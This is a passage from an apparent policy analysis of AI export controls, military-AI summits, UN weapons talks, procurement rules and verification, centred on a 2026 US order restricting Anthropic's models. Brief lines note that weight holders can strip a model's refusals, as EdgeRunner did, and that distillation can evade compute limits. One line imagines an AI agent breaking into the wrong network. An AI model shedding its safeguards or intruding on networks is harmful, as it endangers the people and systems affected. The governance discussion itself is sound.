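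Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, because it could not block only foreigners at short notice. An online service can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but the order applied by citizenship. It covered foreigners living in the United States, such as a Canadian in Texas, and exempted Americans abroad. To obey it without shutting out Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of every user, including every employee of its corporate customers.

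The government then retreated in two steps:

- On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".
- On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, while Anthropic worked with the government on giving more organisations access to Mythos 5.

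S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, perhaps because Mythos never became publicly available. The restrictions lasted 18 days, from the first letter to the last. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

### The legal objections

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

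Mayer Brown's lawyers found problems with both the subject of the order and its reach. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS had left them on its website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

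It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identified no such item. The power concerning military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Russian officer and a Canadian accountant. The lawyers accepted, however, that the public record gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

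Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order because it had employees in Canada who used Fable 5. The government's retreat probably removed most of the practical reason for the suit, so whether remote access is an export may stay unresolved until BIS tries this again.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to how BIS had acted. Kessler told them that an is-informed letter does not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

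The best defence of a letter is that it is faster than a public rule, which takes months to write. In that time, people could do a lot of damage with a model that writes exploits. But the need for speed does not explain why the order had to stay private or cover only one developer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with certain measurable abilities into a temporary category on its control list. Every developer would then know where the limit was.

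### Controlling access and controlling weights

The order showed that a government can cut off access to a model quickly. Anthropic could shut down both models because it ran them on computers it controlled, and it could turn them back on just as easily. If it had sold copies of the weights to foreign companies, the order could not have recovered them.

The order was also indiscriminate. It shut out American customers, whom it was not meant to affect, and foreign organisations that were using the models for defence. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Chatham House points out that such restrictions also shut out foreign AI safety institutes. In July, weeks after the government gave way, the UK's AISI ran the tests in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. A lasting ban might have prevented those tests and left the US knowing less about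 its own model.

A ban on foreign users also works poorly against its main targets, because they can get around it. The campaigns to imitate Claude used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a foreign intelligence service could find an American to open an account for it. The ban would still stop a law-abiding company in Canada from using the model.

Licences seem better suited to controlling weights than access. Developers rarely send weights abroad, and when they do, the transfer is deliberate and cannot be undone. Officials therefore have good reason to check each transfer, and there are few enough for them to do so. Access involves millions of small transactions that the developer can stop at any time. For a model like Mythos, a list of approved organisations makes more sense than a nationality test, and the government had such a list by 26 June. Neither kind of control would prevent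 theft.

The order's most lasting effect may be as a threat to developers who stay out of a voluntary arrangement with the government. Under that arrangement, set up by an executive order in June 2026, developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement fits AI badly

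A single country's export controls work poorly if a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Since 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement has helped governments coordinate their controls. Its 42 members, which include the US, most of Europe and Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items. Each member decides under its own law whether to license a sale. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no member can veto another's exports.

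A list works well for a machine tool. The machine has a measurable precision, weighs several tonnes and has to pass through customs. Models differ in three ways that matter here:

- **People can copy them.** A licence for one machine allows one machine. A buyer with a licence for one set of weights can make a thousand copies, and no customs officer will see any of them.
- **People can alter them.** A list has to define an item by something measurable, such as the 10^26 calculations in the January 2025 rule. But a developer can distil a large model into a smaller one that falls below the limit and keeps much of its ability. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's refusals, as EdgeRunner did, without changing anything that a list would normally measure.
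- **Developers can serve them remotely.** The customer gets the benefit of the model while the listed item stays where it is.

The members also change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can block a new entry. They normally update the lists once a year, while the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their release.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's closest precedent for controlling AI is its control on "intrusion software", which members agreed in December 2013 after European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. It covers the systems that create, deliver and control such software, and the know-how for developing it. When the US proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to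 attacks, and the American rule took effect in March 2022.

Hacking tools continued to leak while governments were introducing export controls. The European Union's controls were already in force in July 2015, when a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included working exploits, and criminals were using one within days. The Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit in 2017. Peter Williams first contacted his Russian buyer in April 2022, a month after the American rule took effect. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets rather than exporting without a licence.

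Despite these cases, the control had some effect. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, which made it harder for the company to sell to governments outside Europe. Prevented sales leave little public trace, so nobody can count them. But the control governs companies that apply for licences, and the worst known losses came from hackers and an insider. A Wassenaar entry for model weights would probably also restrict sales by companies but do little to stop theft by hackers or insiders.

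### The REAIM summits

Export controls restrict who can obtain a system, while most international proposals for military AI concern how armed forces use it. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Each summit has produced a legally non-binding statement that governments can endorse.

Support for the summit statements grew and then fell. According to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), 58 states endorsed the first statement and 63 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 names in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international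 studies in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña statement was the first of the three that neither the US nor China supported, and that it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

The 20 principles agreed in A Coruña include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Governments also promised to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Each government can decide what that phrase excludes, so a signatory could keep nearly everything secret.

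GC REAIM, the commission the Dutch government launched at the first summit, was more ambitious. Its 2025 report calls for states to make binding commitments to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and to negotiate an agreement on AI incidents. The agreement would include some openness about military AI in peacetime. The commission also wants an international repository of incidents.

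The model for the agreement is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. After American and Soviet ships and aircraft had a series of accidents in the 1960s, the two governments agreed on rules for how they should behave near each other. The commission thinks this succeeded because it dealt with one danger, an accidental war that neither side wanted. The comparison works well for drones that patrol close to each other, but less well for an AI agent that breaks into the wrong network. Two captains both know that their ships have collided, while the victim of a computer intrusion may never learn who was responsible.

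The commission also addresses repurposing more directly than most proposals do. It asks developers of general-purpose AI to create ways of tracking whether anyone has turned their systems to military use, which governments could use to monitor end users. A developer that hosts its own model could do some of this by checking its logs for suspicious patterns. But DeepSeek cannot track downloaded copies of its models, and Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Tracking would therefore work better for ordinary commercial accounts than for the military systems that matter most.

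### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The only talks that could soon lead to a treaty concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. The final session ran all night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year. The conference instead asked members "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument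 that might not be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the US. Both countries had opposed binding rules before the conference, so Russia may just have been the last to object.

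Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, outside the convention. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They got strong treaties quickly, but the US, Russia and China never joined either. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put pressure on those three countries, but it would not bind the armed forces that spend the most on such weapons.

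Even a strong treaty would not address most of the problems contractors create. It could prohibit a drone that chooses human targets without supervision, but it would not stop an engineer from selling the drone's software or an analyst from using a chatbot to profile protesters.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in general, with 159 votes in favour, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the main effect is to keep the subject on the agenda.

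### Putting the rules into contracts

A government can make demands of its own suppliers without a treaty. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue that procurement is the best time to turn broad principles into specific duties. The most important stages are writing the requirements, when an army can specify an acceptable error rate before any company has designed the product, and signing the contract, when it can settle what the supplier must prove and who is responsible if the system fails.

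Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods, and to discuss procurement in international talks. A small company could then build a product to a known standard instead of learning the army's requirements halfway through development.

Governments can make their summit commitments enforceable in court by writing them into contracts with suppliers. A foreign victim cannot sue over a government's endorsement of "robust testing" at a summit, but a government whose contract requires 500 hours of testing in fog can refuse to pay a supplier that skips them. However, the government can waive those terms when it is in a hurry. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that had sped up their buying were keeping their earlier commitments.

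The proposals cover AI for military operations, such as weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, and exclude logistics, health services and personnel. They would therefore apply to the Maven Smart System but not to most office work on GenAI.mil.

### UNIDIR's procurement exercise

In 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran an exercise at five regional meetings to find out what governments would ask of suppliers. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Afina, describes the exercise. Government delegations and some outside experts played officials in a fictional country whose conflict was getting worse. In the scenario, they had two months to buy three systems: one for jamming an enemy's radio and radar, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software to help commanders decide, among other things, when to use force.

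UNIDIR offered ten safeguards, and each participant voted for three per system. Because the meetings differed in size, Afina compared each safeguard's share of a region's votes. The highest possible share was a third, because nobody could vote for the same safeguard twice for the same system. An even spread would have given each safeguard 10%.

| System | Safeguards that did best across regions |
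|---|---|
| Jamming | Information from before deployment, the buyer's control of maintenance, consistent reliability |
| Surveillance swarm | Consistent reliability, regular performance reviews, information from before deployment |
| Decision support | Regular legal reviews, information from before deployment, consistent reliability |

Participants valued information from before deployment, such as training data and test results, for all three systems. They worried that a system trained elsewhere would not account for local conditions. They put more weight on the law for the system that could influence a decision to kill.

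Three safeguards got little support in any region: reviews by an independent third party, control over how the system is retired, and a back door that would let the supplier look for new weaknesses. Independent review got almost no votes in the Middle East and West Asia, though European and North American participants were more open to it. Many participants also wanted to take over all maintenance from the supplier, but acknowledged that their countries lacked the staff to do it.

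The low score for retiring systems is worrying because a forgotten copy on an old server is easy to steal. That safeguard, which included deleting data, was one of the few on the list that would help against leaks. None of the ten safeguards dealt directly with protecting a model's weights. Participants discussed end-user agreements, ways of tracing where a system goes, and contract terms against selling to an adversary, but they did not vote on these.

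In the second part, which the European and North American meeting skipped for lack of time, the system worked as intended but caused unintended harm, and then malfunctioned. Participants wanted to suspend it at once, send in investigators, check the supplier's liability under the contract and inform the neighbouring countries. Officials from poorer countries worried that they might have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier. Some participants suggested reporting such incidents internationally so that others could learn from them.

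Afina warns that the votes show the participants' priorities, not their regions' positions. Officials can also promise openness about an invented accident more easily than about a real one. The exercise is better evidence of what they find hard to accept, because they had little reason to reject independent review in a game unless it bothered them.

### What each proposal covers

| Measure | Legal force | Leaks | Repurposing | Battlefield use |
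|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Binding on sellers | Unlicensed sales, but not theft | Partly, through conditions on end use | No |
| REAIM summit principles | None | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes |
| GC REAIM's advice | None unless states negotiate the agreements | Partly, through secure disposal of old systems | Yes, through tracking by developers | Yes |
| UN talks | None so far | No | Only if someone turns a system into an autonomous weapon | Yes |
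| SIPRI's procurement proposals | None until a government puts them into contracts | If the contract covers security | If the contract requires new tests for new uses | Yes |

International rules are weakest on leaks. Diplomats have spent years on weapons that choose their own targets, which are visible and frightening, while theft has mostly been left to each country's police and security services. This is partly sensible, since a treaty would not have stopped Peter Williams. Repurposing is also poorly covered, because much of the adaptation happens after export officials review a system at its sale and before weapons lawyers review it as a weapon.

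### Would states accept inspection?

The main objection to any binding international rule is that nobody could check whether states obey it. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, without having to open the missiles, and any trained expert could check the result.

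No instrument can verify what an AI model does without revealing sensitive details about it. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet good enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspector would probably need to run the model on many realistic tasks, which would show a rival what the system can do and what fools it. An inspector with access to the weights could also try to copy them.

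An inspection result would also go out of date quickly, because an army can replace a model overnight, while a missile stays the same for months after inspectors count it. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, could show that a model is the one inspectors tested without revealing the weights. But it could not show whether the army was running a different model in another building.

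States might refuse inspection even if the technology existed. The participants in UNIDIR's exercise worried about confidentiality even with reviewers they would hire themselves, so they are unlikely to welcome an inspector from a hostile country. Nuclear arms control is also in trouble despite its instruments. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

This is a strong case against a treaty that depends on foreign inspectors, but there are at least three ways to reduce the risk without them.

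The first is for each state to check its own suppliers. The reviewers can have security clearances, and some participants in UNIDIR's exercise suggested that a parliamentary body or another part of government do the checking. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether any new weapon would break international law, but they do not have to show the review to anyone. Directive 3000.09 sets up a similar internal check in the US. A government that wants a weapon badly enough may review it leniently, but shared standards would at least let its own parliament and courts see what it had skipped.

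States could also tell each other about incidents. Fujimoto and Benz recommend such confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits on weapons. A notice can report that a drone crossed the border at a certain time, that nobody ordered it to, and that its operators have grounded the others, all without revealing the drone's design. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty that requires early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

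A state will be tempted to hide an incident that nobody else has noticed. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden before Moscow admitted anything, but an AI agent might leave no sign of which country it came from. Incident notices are therefore most likely to work when the other side will see the event anyway and might mistake it for an attack. Fortunately, these are also the cases in which failing to give notice is most likely to start a war.

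The third way is to limit transfers, which a country can do without inspecting the buyer's secret programmes. This works best for chips, which are physical, countable and made by only a few companies. A country that steals a frontier model still needs many chips to run it at scale. Chatham House argues that restrictions will never fully stop chips and models from spreading. That is probably true, but a delay of a year or two could still help if defenders use it to repair their software.
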